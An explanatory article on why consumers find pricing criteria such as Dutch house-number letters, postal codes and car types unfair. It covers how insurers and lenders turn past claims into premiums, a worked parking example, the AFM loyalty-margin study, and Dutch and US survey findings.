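# Seemingly irrelevant criteria in automated decisions: why postal codes and car types strike consumers as unfair

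## What is a seemingly irrelevant criterion?

A seemingly irrelevant criterion is a fact about a person that affects a decision about them, although they see no connection between the two. Postal codes and types of car are common examples, and insurers, lenders and utilities can use them to set prices and conditions. In the best-known case, some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their house number included a letter, as in 10A or 40B.

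Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, reported the practice in 2015. It found that a man living at number 83A in The Hague paid €105 more than his neighbour at number 83 for exactly the same car insurance, according to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015). The association also compared 31 insurers operating in the province of Utrecht. Seventeen took the general postcode into account, and seven of those also looked at the two letters after the four digits, which narrow a Dutch postcode down to a street or part of one. Three (SNS Reaal, BLG Wonen and Vivat) even used the letter after the house number.

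SNS Reaal declined to explain the difference, citing competition. ASR, another insurer, answered that premiums vary where the housing in a street is mixed. This begins to explain the difference, but not why the type of housing should matter for a car. Consumentenbond called the insurers' policies on risk very unclear and wanted them to be based on public statistics. As DutchNews.nl reported it, the complaint was about secrecy, and Consumentenbond did not ask insurers to stop using the letter.

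Van Bekkum (2026) opens the doctoral thesis *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* with the house numbers, and adds that Consumentenbond still found price differences within a single street in 2022, after the report. A driver could pay up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car. The television programme Radar had investigated independently in 2021 and reached similar conclusions.

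### Some vocabulary

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes or helps to make. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published in 2020) covers both fully and partly automated decisions. For example, a spam filter removes messages without asking anyone, while a bank employee may decide on a loan after a program has assessed the applicant's creditworthiness. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks many of the risks are similar in both cases, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation, either because it seems rational or because following it relieves them of some responsibility.

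Such programs work with correlations. Two facts correlate when knowing one changes the odds of the other. For example, if drivers with a letter in their house number file more claims than drivers without one, the letter and the claims correlate, but the correlation doesn't explain why those drivers file more claims. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that has had the most success in this kind of work, is an automated search for correlations in a set of data, usually to make a prediction.

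A proxy is a recorded fact that a firm uses because it correlates with something the firm has not measured. An insurer cannot observe next year's accidents or how attentively a new customer drives at junctions, so it uses things it can observe instead. In discussions of discrimination, the word has a more sinister sense. Where people of one ethnicity live mostly in one neighbourhood, postal code becomes a proxy for ethnicity, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a firm could deliberately use it to discriminate. A postal code can be a proxy for both accident risk and ethnicity, and the customer cannot tell from the price whether it is.

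Insurers use these facts to sort people into risk classes, which are groups of customers they charge alike because their expected costs are similar on average. *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024) gives an example. Alice gets a low premium because she drives a light car, and past data show that light cars do less damage in accidents. Bob also drives a light car, but he is a senior, and past data show that older drivers have accidents more often, so the insurer puts him in a class with a medium premium. The insurer has not considered how either of them drives.

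The law restricts some of this sorting. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as ethnicity, sex or religion, on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. In insurance, the European Union's non-discrimination directives cover only gender and ethnicity, though many member states have extended the rules. In the parliamentary year 2022–2023, the Dutch government told the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that insurers may more freely use traits that discrimination law does not name, such as level of education, provided this does not cause unlawful indirect discrimination. Such discrimination occurs when a rule that seems neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

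A letter after a house number is not a protected characteristic anywhere in these rules. If it happens not to track ethnicity or gender either, discrimination law has no hold on it, and yet the man at 83A may still feel badly treated. The term for his situation is unfair differentiation: unequal treatment that seems unfair but does not harm a group protected by non-discrimination law. ("Differentiation" on its own is neutral and just means treating people differently, which every insurer does all day.)

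### The objection and its authors

A criterion is seemingly irrelevant when a firm bases a decision about someone on a fact that seems to have nothing to do with the matter at hand. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) illustrate this with credit decisions in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*. A customer might find it reasonable that a store checks her salary and credit record before lending to her, but she may feel wronged if it turns her down because of her postal code or the type of car she drives. About the Dutch insurers, they ask, "what does one's house number have to do with driving qualities?"

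They write that the insurers had presumably found a correlation in past data between such addresses and car accidents, and that an insurer has little need to know the cause as long as the house number predicts accidents reliably enough. They claim only that people may find such a decision unfair, for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or any other protected characteristic, and do not argue that using the number is wrong. Van Bekkum and colleagues likewise grant that a decision can seem unfair to a consumer without being unfair.

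The idea is recent, and Zuiderveen Borgesius has been involved in most of its development. In 2019 he wrote a report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, warning of differentiation that existing law does not cover. According to van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius added the element of *feeling* unfair in later work. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius then gave three reasons why differentiation might be unfair even when no protected group suffers: it can deepen inequality between rich and poor, it can rest on seemingly irrelevant criteria, and it can produce incorrect predictions about individuals. When van Bekkum and colleagues applied the idea to insurance, they dropped incorrect predictions as a separate item and added two others: customers' lack of influence over the premium and the exclusion of some customers from insurance altogether. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and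 colleagues (2025) later surveyed 999 Dutch adults for *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, and respondents rated nearly all the practices presented to them as unfair.

Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote or co-wrote all of these except the thesis, which he supervised, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be. Van Bekkum holds that unfair differentiation needs to be filled in from a consumer's perspective, which is why he turned to a survey. A survey suits a category defined by people's feelings, but it can only establish that a practice seems unfair to many people, so someone who wants to forbid the practice will need a further argument.

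### Why "seemingly"

A criterion is seemingly irrelevant when a customer doesn't see why it matters for a particular decision, so the same criterion can seem relevant in one case and irrelevant in another. Car type seems relevant to car insurance, because a heavy car does more damage, but looks odd on a loan application. A postal code makes sense to most people in home insurance, because burglary is more common in some neighbourhoods than in others, but makes less sense to them for credit. Perceived relevance can also vary with the person. Most people can see why a life insurer would care how much they walk, but van Bekkum and colleagues mention the customer in a wheelchair, whose step count doesn't indicate life expectancy.

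The firm may have good evidence of a link that the customer does not see, though the strength of that evidence varies. Van Bekkum and colleagues describe two situations that look identical to the customer. In the first, the insurer has found a correlation that it cannot explain, but uses it because it predicts claims. Their invented examples are being born in a certain month and having a first name that starts with D. In the second, the insurer understands the cause and the customer does not. Suppose that cars of a certain colour have more accidents because many houses in certain cities are the same colour, which makes the cars hard for other people to see in some kinds of light. The insurer puts owners of such cars in a separate class and charges them more, but the customer sees only a web form that asks for the colour of the car, followed by a higher price.

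A sentence or two would give the car owner the missing information. For the birth month, there is no explanation to give beyond the fact that people born in that month have filed more claims. Van Bekkum's account of the house numbers leans towards missing information. In *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, a Radboud University news item about his thesis, he says that insurers point to a statistical correlation, for example with income or crime in a neighbourhood, and he accepts that it may well exist. The public never hears this explanation and sees only the difference in price, and he blames the trouble on this lack of transparency.

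Consumers who find a criterion irrelevant are not necessarily mistaken. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, the sociologist Kiviat asked a nationally representative US sample how fair it is for car insurers and lenders to use various types of personal information. People drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that the data predict insurance claims and loan defaults. So a person can accept the statistics and still question whether a fact is relevant, because they think relevance requires more than predictive power, and they may be right.

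### Four complaints that come along with it

Irrelevance is only one of several objections the man at 83A could raise to his premium. He cannot reasonably change his house number, and he may never have had an accident. People who live at addresses with letters may be poorer than their neighbours. He may also think his address is none of a car insurer's business. People tend to raise these objections together, but the last four can also apply to a criterion whose relevance nobody doubts, and such cases make it easier to see that the objections are different.

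A criterion can be outside a consumer's control without seeming irrelevant. Bob pays more for insurance because he is old. He cannot change his age, but he can see how it might relate to accidents. To explain why lack of control bothers people, van Bekkum and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble, such as buying a share that rises. Brute luck is the outcome of a risk the person never chose to run, such as being hit by a meteorite. The researchers expect premiums to depend more on brute luck as insurers use more types of data. A criterion can also seem irrelevant even when the consumer controls it. For example, a buyer can choose the colour of a new car but may still find colour a senseless basis for a premium.

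Consumers can complain that a prediction is wrong about them even when the criteria are sensible. Suppose a lender looks only at salary and payment history, and rejects a group in which 19 out of 20 applicants would have repaid in full. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a customer like this, a woman who has never missed a payment but belongs to a group in which 5 per cent leave a bad debt. Strictly speaking, the forecast about her was not false, since it gave only a 5 per cent chance of a bad debt. She objects to being judged by her group, and would object just as much whether the lender had picked the group by salary or by postal code.

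Fitness trackers illustrate how poor people could end up paying more. A life insurer may give a discount to customers whose tracker shows an active life, and the link between exercise and health is well known. If well-paid people more often work from home and can go for a run in the middle of the day, while factory workers cannot, the discounts go mostly to people who need them least. Van Bekkum and colleagues add that the opposite could happen, because people who deliver mail or work in a warehouse are on their feet while office workers sit. The step count is equally relevant to health in both cases.

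Privacy is the clearest case of the four. Some car insurers offer a discount to drivers who accept a device that records how fast they drive, how hard they brake and how they steer. This is called behaviour-based insurance, because the price depends on the individual customer's monitored behaviour. Driving is clearly relevant to car insurance, but a driver can still object to being monitored. A house number raises the opposite problem, since anyone can see it from the street but it seems irrelevant to driving. In a short article that shares its title with the longer paper, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius leave open whether the intrusion makes behaviour-based insurance less attractive to customers than pricing based on ever larger collections of data about them.

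## How does a postal code or a type of car come to change a price?

A car insurer sells a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, so it bases the price on what earlier customers cost. A postal code or a type of car changes the price when earlier customers who shared it claimed more, or less, than others.

### From past claims to a quote

To calculate a price, the insurer starts with a file of past policies. Each row covers one customer for one year and shows what the insurer knew about them, whether they claimed and how much the claims cost. Most of the facts are there because they are easy to collect. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, give the example of annual mileage, which would reveal a lot about the risk but which the insurer cannot observe when the customer signs. The insurer instead uses the address, the driver's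 age and the power of the car as proxies, because it can easily get them.

From the file, the insurer estimates what a customer will cost in a year:

*expected cost = claim frequency × average claim*

The claim frequency is the number of claims per policy per year. If 5 in 100 customers claim once a year and the average claim is €4,000, the expected cost is €200 per customer. It helps to keep the claim frequency and the average claim separate, because a fact may affect only one of them. For Alice and Bob, the light car lowers the average claim and Bob's age raises the claim frequency.

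Actuaries, who do the statistics for insurers, usually fit a generalised linear model to the file. In car insurance this commonly leads to a formula with one multiplier for each fact:

*premium = base × multiplier for fact 1 × multiplier for fact 2 × …*

A multiplier of 1.2 adds 20 per cent to the price, and a multiplier of 1 leaves it unchanged. Software finds the set of multipliers that together best fit past claims. If young people often drive a certain sports car, the car's multiplier therefore reflects only the difference in claims that the drivers' ages do not explain. The same multiplier also adds more to a high premium than to a low one. A 20 per cent surcharge for an address is €40 on a premium of €200 and €160 on a premium of €800, so a young driver with a high premium pays far more for the same address than an older neighbour with a low one.

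Grari and his co-authors, two of whom worked for the insurer AXA, write that these models appeal to insurers partly because the predicted costs over the past data add up to exactly the actual costs, so on average the premiums cover the claims. The total can be right even if many individual prices are wrong.

Postal codes and makes and versions of cars need extra work, because there are so many of them and most have few claims. Grari and colleagues describe the usual solution. The insurer first predicts claims from facts about the customer, such as age, leaving out the area and the car. It then fits a second model to the errors of this prediction, using data about the area, such as the crime rate or the number of thefts. A similar model covers the car, using data on features such as airbags and emergency braking. The insurer may use more than a hundred such outside variables. The area and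 car models each produce a score. The insurer often smooths the scores so that neighbouring areas get similar ones, then groups them into a few risk levels. A final model sets the price from the customer's own facts and the two scores.

In this procedure, the insurer uses the postal code mainly to look up other facts about the area, so it can score even a neighbourhood where it has never had a customer. The area score estimates whatever the customer's own facts don't explain. That may be traffic, theft, parking or something else that varies from place to place, and the insurer doesn't have to find out which. Smoothing should prevent large jumps between neighbours, which suggests that the Dutch house-number letters entered the price in some other way, perhaps as a sign of the type of housing.

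The AFM, the Dutch regulator of financial markets, distinguishes between the technical premium and the actual premium in *A fair premium for loyal policyholders* (2025). The technical premium is the amount the insurer expects to need to cover claims and the costs of selling and running the policy, including payments to intermediaries. The insurer then sets the actual premium, which is what the customer pays after discounts and before insurance tax. A fact about the customer can affect either amount.

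### A letter that stands for a parking space

An invented example shows how a letter in an address can predict car accidents without having anything to do with them. Suppose that cars parked on the street have an 8 per cent claim rate per year, that cars kept in a garage have a 4 per cent rate, and that the average claim is €4,000. Half the drivers at lettered addresses park on the street, perhaps because a house split into flats rarely has a garage for each flat. Only a quarter of other drivers do. The insurer records the letter but doesn't ask about parking, so its file shows two claim rates:

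*lettered addresses: ½ × 8% + ½ × 4% = 6%*

*other addresses: ¼ × 8% + ¾ × 4% = 5%*

At €4,000 per claim, the expected costs are €240 and €200. The pricing formula therefore has a base of €200 and a multiplier of 1.2 for the letter. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

| Address | Parking | Claim rate | Expected cost | Premium based on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a letter | Street | 8% | €320 | €240 |
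| With a letter | Garage | 4% | €160 | €240 |
| Without a letter | Street | 8% | €320 | €200 |
| Without a letter | Garage | 4% | €160 | €200 |

The insurer breaks even on both classes. At lettered addresses, half the drivers have a garage and pay €80 too much, and the other half have none and pay €80 too little. The letter predicts claims correctly, but no driver in the class has an expected cost of €240.

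Insurers often appeal to actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer should pay in line with what the insurer expects people like them to cost. A driver at number 83A who has a garage pays €240, which satisfies the principle if "people like them" means people with a letter in their address. If it means people with a garage, she should pay €160. The principle doesn't specify which group to use, and in practice that depends on what the insurer has recorded.

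Now suppose the insurer starts asking about parking. Drivers who park on the street have a claim rate of 8 per cent and drivers with a garage have a rate of 4 per cent, whether or not their address has a letter. Once the insurer knows where the car is parked, the letter adds nothing to the forecast. The base therefore becomes €160, parking on the street gets a multiplier of 2, and the multiplier for the letter falls to 1. In practice, the letter would probably not lose all its predictive value. If lettered addresses were also more common in narrow streets, for example, the letter would still help predict claims until the insurer measured the width of the street as well.

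An insurer might prefer not to use such a crude criterion, but competition makes avoiding it expensive. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, explain that if there were only one insurer, it could charge everyone the same price. Suppose one driver in ten lives at a lettered address. An insurer that ignores the letter needs €204 from every customer to cover its claims. A rival that uses the letter can charge the other nine €200, leaving the first insurer with customers who pay €204 but cost €240.

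The same pressure should reward an insurer that asks about parking, since it could win over all the drivers with garages. But a customer who learns that a garage halves the premium has a reason to claim to have one, and checking costs money. The insurer gets the address anyway and can check it easily. Insurers can therefore go a long time without measuring a cause, even when they all suspect what it is.

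Even perfect information would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Barry and Charpentier show this by splitting the variation in customers' yearly costs into two parts. If *Y* is a customer's claims cost and *Θ* is everything that determines their risk, then:

*Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])*

The term with *E[Y | Θ]* inside the variance is the variation in expected cost between customers, who bear it by paying different premiums. The remaining term is the variation due to luck among customers with the same risk, which the insurer bears. Suppose that each driver at a lettered address claims at most once a year and that every claim costs exactly €4,000. The total variance is then 902,400, and the difference in parking accounts for 6,400 of it, or 0.7 per cent. So although parking doubles the risk, it is a poor predictor of who will have an accident this year. It becomes useful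 only over thousands of policies, where the letter is useful too.

### Causes that the insurer has not measured

The parking example closely resembles a dispute in American lawsuits of the 1980s over the use of gender in car insurance. The plaintiffs argued that women had lower claims costs because they drove less, so mileage was the cause and gender only a poor approximation of it. Barry and Charpentier, who recount the dispute, warn that a direct cause is very hard to establish, and that what people accept as one depends partly on the time and place. A real insurer can't assume the cause, as the invented parking example does, and has only the correlation and a plausible explanation.

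Sometimes an insurer knows what its proxy stands for. Van Bekkum describes Finvita, a Dutch life insurance product sold online, whose provider wanted to charge more to people likely to die earlier. Poorer people in the Netherlands die years earlier on average, and income correlates with postal code, so the insurer charged more in poorer postal codes. Experts consulted by the Dutch non-discrimination regulator confirmed that income and postal code predict life expectancy well. The insurer also considered age, smoking and health, but a rich person in a poor neighbourhood still paid more because the neighbours had low incomes.

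A postal code sometimes affects the cost of a service directly, rather than serving as a proxy for something else. Van Bekkum gives the example of energy companies, which have a causal reason to charge by region because delivering energy costs more in some regions than in others.

The unmeasured cause may also be how other people treated those in the data. Barry and Charpentier retell a medical case from the 1990s, in which researchers trained a neural network (a program that adjusts many internal settings until its outputs fit past examples) to identify high-risk pneumonia patients. It classified patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done well in the data, where doctors knew how dangerous pneumonia was for them and treated them much more quickly. The correlation was real, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthma patients home would have removed the treatment that produced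 it. An insurer can face a similar problem if a class had few claims because of a precaution that has since ended.

### What machine learning changes

Traditionally, an actuary decided which facts to collect and how to group them. Barry and Charpentier stress how much judgement this involved, since a questionnaire reflects its designer's ideas about what makes a customer risky. Machine learning automates much of the choice of variables, so an insurer can try many more. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can also find relationships between variables that no analyst specified. The letter may then have no single multiplier. It could raise the price for one type of car in one kind of neighbourhood and lower it for another, and even the insurer may have trouble explaining its effect on the price.

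Data-intensive underwriting means setting insurance terms by searching many kinds of data for facts that predict claims. Possible sources, according to Van Bekkum, include web searches, shopping habits from bank accounts, and selfies from which software estimates a person's age. Barry and Charpentier mention researchers who proposed using images of where people live to predict how often they have car accidents. Such pricing would be harder to explain than pricing by address alone, because the customer would not know which feature of the house or street had raised the premium, and the insurer might not either.

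As far as outsiders can tell, insurers have put few of these possibilities into practice. Barry and Charpentier wrote in 2022 that pricing models had not changed significantly and that new products were still mostly pilots. The European insurance supervisor EIOPA surveyed insurers in June 2023 and found that most had chosen simpler algorithms that they could explain, such as advanced regressions and decision trees, although some already used AI to assess risks. Van Bekkum cites this survey and describes British insurers as more willing than Dutch ones to use machine learning in underwriting. But he did not interview insurers, and he acknowledges that they may use far more AI than is publicly known. The survey is also more than three years old, so practice may have changed since then.

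Van Bekkum's 2026 thesis concentrates on machine learning that predicts claims and excludes generative AI, which includes language models such as those behind ChatGPT. He notes that insurers are looking for ways to use generative AI in their work and that Microsoft has an experimental version of its Copilot assistant for insurance. He suggests that future research examine how such systems affect an insurer's workflow. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that insurers let language models set premiums. A language model could still affect prices indirectly, for instance if an insurer used one to turn letters and claim reports into new facts for its pricing model.

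### Phones, email addresses and unpaid bills

The best-known figures on seemingly irrelevant criteria in lending come from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery, which amounts to a short loan. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues (2020) studied about 250,000 purchases from October 2015 to December 2016 to see whether the traces people leave when they visit a website could predict who would not pay.

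About 0.9 per cent of all customers defaulted. The rate was 0.74 per cent for orders from desktop computers and 2.14 per cent for orders from mobile phones. It was 1.07 per cent for Apple's mobile operating system and 1.79 per cent for Android. For customers with an email address from T-Online, a relatively expensive German internet provider, it was 0.51 per cent, compared with 1.96 per cent for customers with a Yahoo address.

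The researchers then compared a model based on such traces with the score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's payment histories. They measured how often each one ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. The credit score did so 68.3 per cent of the time, the digital traces 69.6 per cent, and the two together 73.6 per cent. So the traces were about as informative as the payment history and contained information that it lacked.

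A lender's expected loss is the chance of default times the amount lost, which is the same form as an insurer's expected cost. If a defaulter pays nothing, the expected loss on a €300 order is about €1.50 for a T-Online customer and €5.90 for a Yahoo customer. The shop might therefore ask the Yahoo customer to pay in advance, although 98 per cent of Yahoo customers did pay.

Most of these traces are probably proxies for something else. An iPhone costs more than most Android phones, so the operating system is a clue to income, as is an expensive internet provider. The numbers come from one shop ten years ago, and both the phone market and each email provider's customers have changed since. A lender that still used the old multipliers would be relying on links that may have weakened or disappeared. People can also switch to another email provider for free once they learn that it matters.

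### Correlations that arise by chance

A criterion can affect a price even if it has no real connection with claims. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 such facts and keeps every one whose correlation with past claims would arise by chance at most one time in twenty. About 50 will pass. Van Bekkum's examples of odd correlations include having an even house number and, from the writer Cathy O'Neil, spending more than half of one's days on streets whose names start with J. Such a pattern may have a hidden cause, but anyone who tests enough street names and birth months will find a few that match past claims by chance.

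Small classes make this worse. Among 500 drivers with a true claim rate of 5 per cent, the insurer should expect 25 claims a year. Nearly one time in five, luck alone will produce 30 or more, and the class will appear to have a rate of at least 6 per cent. That excess is as large as the gap between the two kinds of address in the parking example. It would probably vanish the next year, while the parking gap was real and would recur, but the insurer could not tell the two cases apart from the first year's file.

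The usual remedy is to test each finding on claims that were not used in the search. Of the 50 useless facts, only two or three would pass the same test again. Insurers have a good reason to do this, because a chance finding loses them money. Customers who are overcharged because of it can find a better offer elsewhere, while those who are undercharged have every reason to stay. However, the remedy needs plenty of fresh data, and if the insurer keeps testing new candidates on the same data, accidental patterns will get through again.

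According to van Bekkum, some insurers are stricter and use a correlation only when they understand its cause. This should exclude birth months. It is less reliable for patterns that seem easy to explain, because people are good at explaining results they already have. If drivers on streets starting with J had more accidents, for example, someone would probably think of a reason. Barry and Charpentier cite Brian Glenn's research on the stories that actuaries and underwriters tell, both when they choose variables and when they explain the results.

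### Criteria that predict who will stay

The criteria discussed so far all affect the technical premium, because the insurer believes, rightly or wrongly, that they predict cost. An insurer can also use facts about customers to decide how much to charge on top of that premium. Van Bekkum mentions that AI could help insurers estimate the highest price a customer is willing to pay, and that insurers could charge more to people who take little notice of prices. A postal code or a type of phone might then raise the premium of someone whose expected claims are no higher than other customers'.

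The AFM examined whether insurers in the Netherlands did a simple version of this by taking higher margins on loyal customers. It had reason to, because the British regulator had found that insurers built sophisticated models to predict which customers would switch, so as to maximise their profit margins. The Dutch study covered 18 insurers with 31 brands and 47.7 million policies from 2021 to 2023 (a policy that ran for all three years counts three times). It included home contents insurance, liability insurance and three kinds of car insurance.

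A premium that rises over the years is weak evidence of margin personalisation, because the customer's risk may have risen too. The AFM therefore divided the actual premium by the technical premium and compared this ratio between customers in their second year and customers who had stayed for nine years or more. It left out the first year because of welcome discounts. If the ratio was at least 5 per cent higher for the long-standing customers, the AFM counted the difference as margin personalisation.

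A 5 or 10 per cent increase in the ratio applies to the whole price. Suppose the technical premium is €200 and a newer customer pays €210. If the ratio is 10 per cent higher for a loyal customer with the same expected cost, that customer pays €231 and the insurer's profit rises from €10 to €31.

In 2023, 14 of the 30 brands with data for that year, or 47 per cent, had such a difference in at least one product. For ten of them, it was more than 10 per cent. Among the car insurance products, the share of brands with a difference ranged from 19 per cent for basic third-party cover to 30 per cent for comprehensive cover. For home contents insurance it was 23 per cent, and only one brand had a difference in liability insurance. The overall share had fallen from 61 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2022, but the share of brands with a difference above 10 per cent stayed close to a third. The market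 averages showed almost no difference, because other brands earned lower margins on their loyal customers.

The AFM thinks the most likely explanation is that insurers raised the premiums of loyal customers. Another possible explanation it mentions is that some loyal customers have older policies that cover less than newer customers' policies but cost about as much. Loyal customers are worse off in both cases. The AFM's consumer research shows that older people and people with less education or lower incomes switch insurers less often, so loyal customers are also more likely to be vulnerable.

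The study tested only one criterion, how long customers had stayed, so it does not show that Dutch insurers predict loyalty from house numbers or postal codes. It found a difference in margins but did not establish how each insurer had arrived at it. Its method would also work for other criteria. A regulator could compare the ratio of actual to technical premium for customers with and without a letter in their address. If the ratio were higher for those with a letter, they would be paying a larger margin. If only the technical premium were higher, the insurer would at least be treating the letter as a predictor of cost, and the regulator could ask to check that prediction against later claims.

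## Which criteria do people find unfair, and how far does perceived relevance explain it?

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues surveyed 999 Dutch adults, who rated the house number as the least fair of the pricing criteria they were shown. They thought it less fair for a car insurer to consider whether the number is odd or even, or whether it has a letter after it, than to consider the driver's gender.

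The researchers described each practice in a sentence or a short paragraph, for example that a car insurer bases the premium on the customer's postal code. Respondents then rated, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree"), how far they agreed that the practice was fair, that it was logical for an insurer to set the premium that way, and that the policyholder could influence the premium. The researchers introduced the car insurance questions by explaining that insurers predict claims from facts such as age, address and type of car, but gave no reason why any particular fact might matter.

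The respondents came from a commercial panel, and each earned €0.75 for a questionnaire that typically took about eight minutes. The researchers removed 96 people who finished in under four minutes and six who failed both attention checks. People with a middle level of education made up 52 per cent of the sample but 37 per cent of the Dutch population, so the sample is varied but not fully representative.

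The table shows how far each average answer is above or below the neutral midpoint of 3. A score of −1 means people on average disagreed, and −2 would mean everyone disagreed completely.

| Criterion | Fair | Logical | Customer can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even house number | −1.55 | −1.64 | −1.34 |
| Letter in house number | −1.45 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| Colour of the car | −1.38 | −1.47 | −0.78 |
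| Gender | −1.27 | −1.23 | −1.20 |
| Step counter (life insurance) | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.19 |
| Postal code | −0.86 | −0.74 | −0.84 |
| Size of town | −0.85 | −0.73 | −0.79 |
| Poor neighbourhood (life insurance) | −0.81 | −0.54 | −0.86 |
| Maximum speed of the car | −0.70 | −0.71 | −0.39 |
| Age | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.65 |
| Price of the car | +0.17 | +0.27 | +0.29 |
| Driving tracker | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.69 |

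These figures come from the tables in Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues' preprint, and they contradict its text on one point. Both the preprint and the version published in October 2025 list the car's maximum speed as one of only two criteria that respondents found relatively fair, but it scored −0.70, below the midpoint. The price of the car scored above the midpoint, so the researchers probably wrote "maximum speed" where they meant price.

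Almost every score is negative, and irrelevance is unlikely to be the only reason. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) reports a 2016 survey in which more than 80 per cent of Dutch respondents found online price discrimination unfair to some extent. The questionnaire avoided the word "discrimination". According to *Does everyone have a price?* (2025), it described web shops that adjust prices using data about the visitor, such as their country or the time of their visit. Much of the dislike may therefore be of personalised prices in general. In the newer survey, respondents also objected to insurance open only to one group, rating it between −1.12 and −1.22, with little difference between lawyers, hairdressers and the unemployed.

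The differences between criteria are therefore more informative than the low scores. Customers can do little about either their age or the letter in their house number, yet the letter scored 1.2 points lower than age.

### Does a logical criterion seem fair?

In regressions by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, perceived logic accounts for 84 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness (R² = .84), and perceived influence accounts for 54 per cent. The regressions probably compare people rather than criteria, so they may not directly measure how far perceived relevance explains why some criteria seem less fair than others.

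The researchers seem to have averaged each respondent's ratings across the dozen or more practices before running the regression. They report 997 degrees of freedom. In a regression with one predictor, the degrees of freedom equal the number of data points minus two, so 997 fits 999 data points, or one per respondent.

Suppose that Anna answers 2 to every question and Ben answers 4. In a regression on their averages, logic explains fairness perfectly, although neither of them sees any difference between a house number and a driving tracker. Real respondents did see differences, but a general trust in insurers, or a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes, would still raise a person's averages for both logic and fairness. This would appear in the regression as a link between the two.

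The averages in the table allow a better test, because habits like Anna's and Ben's affect all the criteria alike. Across the twelve criteria, perceived logic accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation in average fairness, and perceived influence for about 77 per cent. A strong correlation is easier to get with only twelve criteria, some of them deliberately odd. Still, ranking the criteria by fairness gives almost the same order as ranking them by logic.

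When ratings of a criterion's logic and influence differ, fairness ratings tend to follow logic. Respondents thought customers had about as little influence over a premium based on age (−0.65) as over one based on the car's colour (−0.78), even though buyers choose their car's colour. They nevertheless rated age more than a point fairer. A life insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day, measured by a step counter, was rated close to neutral on influence but −0.93 on fairness, almost the same as its score for logic. The researchers suggest that some people may have been thinking of sore legs, busy schedules, or exercise such as strength training that a step counter records badly.

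For ten of the twelve criteria, the average ratings for logic and fairness lie within 0.13 of each other. They may be this close because many respondents understood the logic statement as another question about fairness. Respondents rated both on the same scale and for the same short description, and in everyday speech "I find it logical that they do this" can simply mean "I don't mind".

Comparing two of the life insurance questions provides a check. In one, an insurer charges more in poorer neighbourhoods, on the grounds that poorer people die earlier and so pay premiums for a shorter time. The other describes the same practice but adds that people with a migration background are poorer on average and therefore pay more. This addition has no bearing on how long anyone lives, so the insurer's reasoning is no better or worse than before. The average fairness rating fell from −0.81 to −1.01,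 as one might expect, but the average logic rating also fell, from −0.54 to −0.84.

So the rating for logic seems to contain some moral judgement. People can find a practice less logical because they have learned something that makes it look less fair. However, the same respondents answered both questions, and some may have taken the extra sentence as a hint to be more critical.

Burglary insurance is a similar case. Respondents were asked about an insurer that charges more in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, and were told that poorer people pay more as a result. The local burglary rate is plainly connected to the risk, yet respondents rated the practice at −0.99 for logic and −1.22 for fairness. They might have found it logical if the question had not mentioned poorer people.

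People rated fairness noticeably lower than logic for only four of the practices. Three of them make poorer people pay more (the burglary example and the two versions of the life insurance example), and the fourth uses age. People apparently can see some logic in a criterion and still object to its consequences. The survey offers little guidance to an insurer that uses house numbers. It shows that people who call a criterion illogical also tend to call it unfair, but not that persuading them of its logic would change their minds about its fairness.

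### The same fact in two markets

Kiviat comes closer to isolating relevance, because she asked the same people about the same types of personal data in two decisions. In February 2019, the polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,095 American adults. They rated 16 types of data that a car insurer might use to predict claims, and 16 that a lender might use to predict late repayment. Ten types appeared in both lists.

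Kiviat's questions also address a weakness of the Dutch survey, whose respondents may have doubted that a house number predicts anything. She told all her respondents that, according to the company, each type of information helps predict claims or late repayment, though some did not believe it.

Seventy-five per cent of respondents found it somewhat or very fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33 per cent found it fair for a lender to do so. The reverse was true of credit reports and scores, which 36 per cent found fair for the insurer to use and 68 per cent for the lender. The table gives the average ratings for all ten shared types, from 1 ("very unfair") to 5 ("very fair").

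| Fact about the customer | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit report or score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of addresses in the past five years | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Social media activity | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

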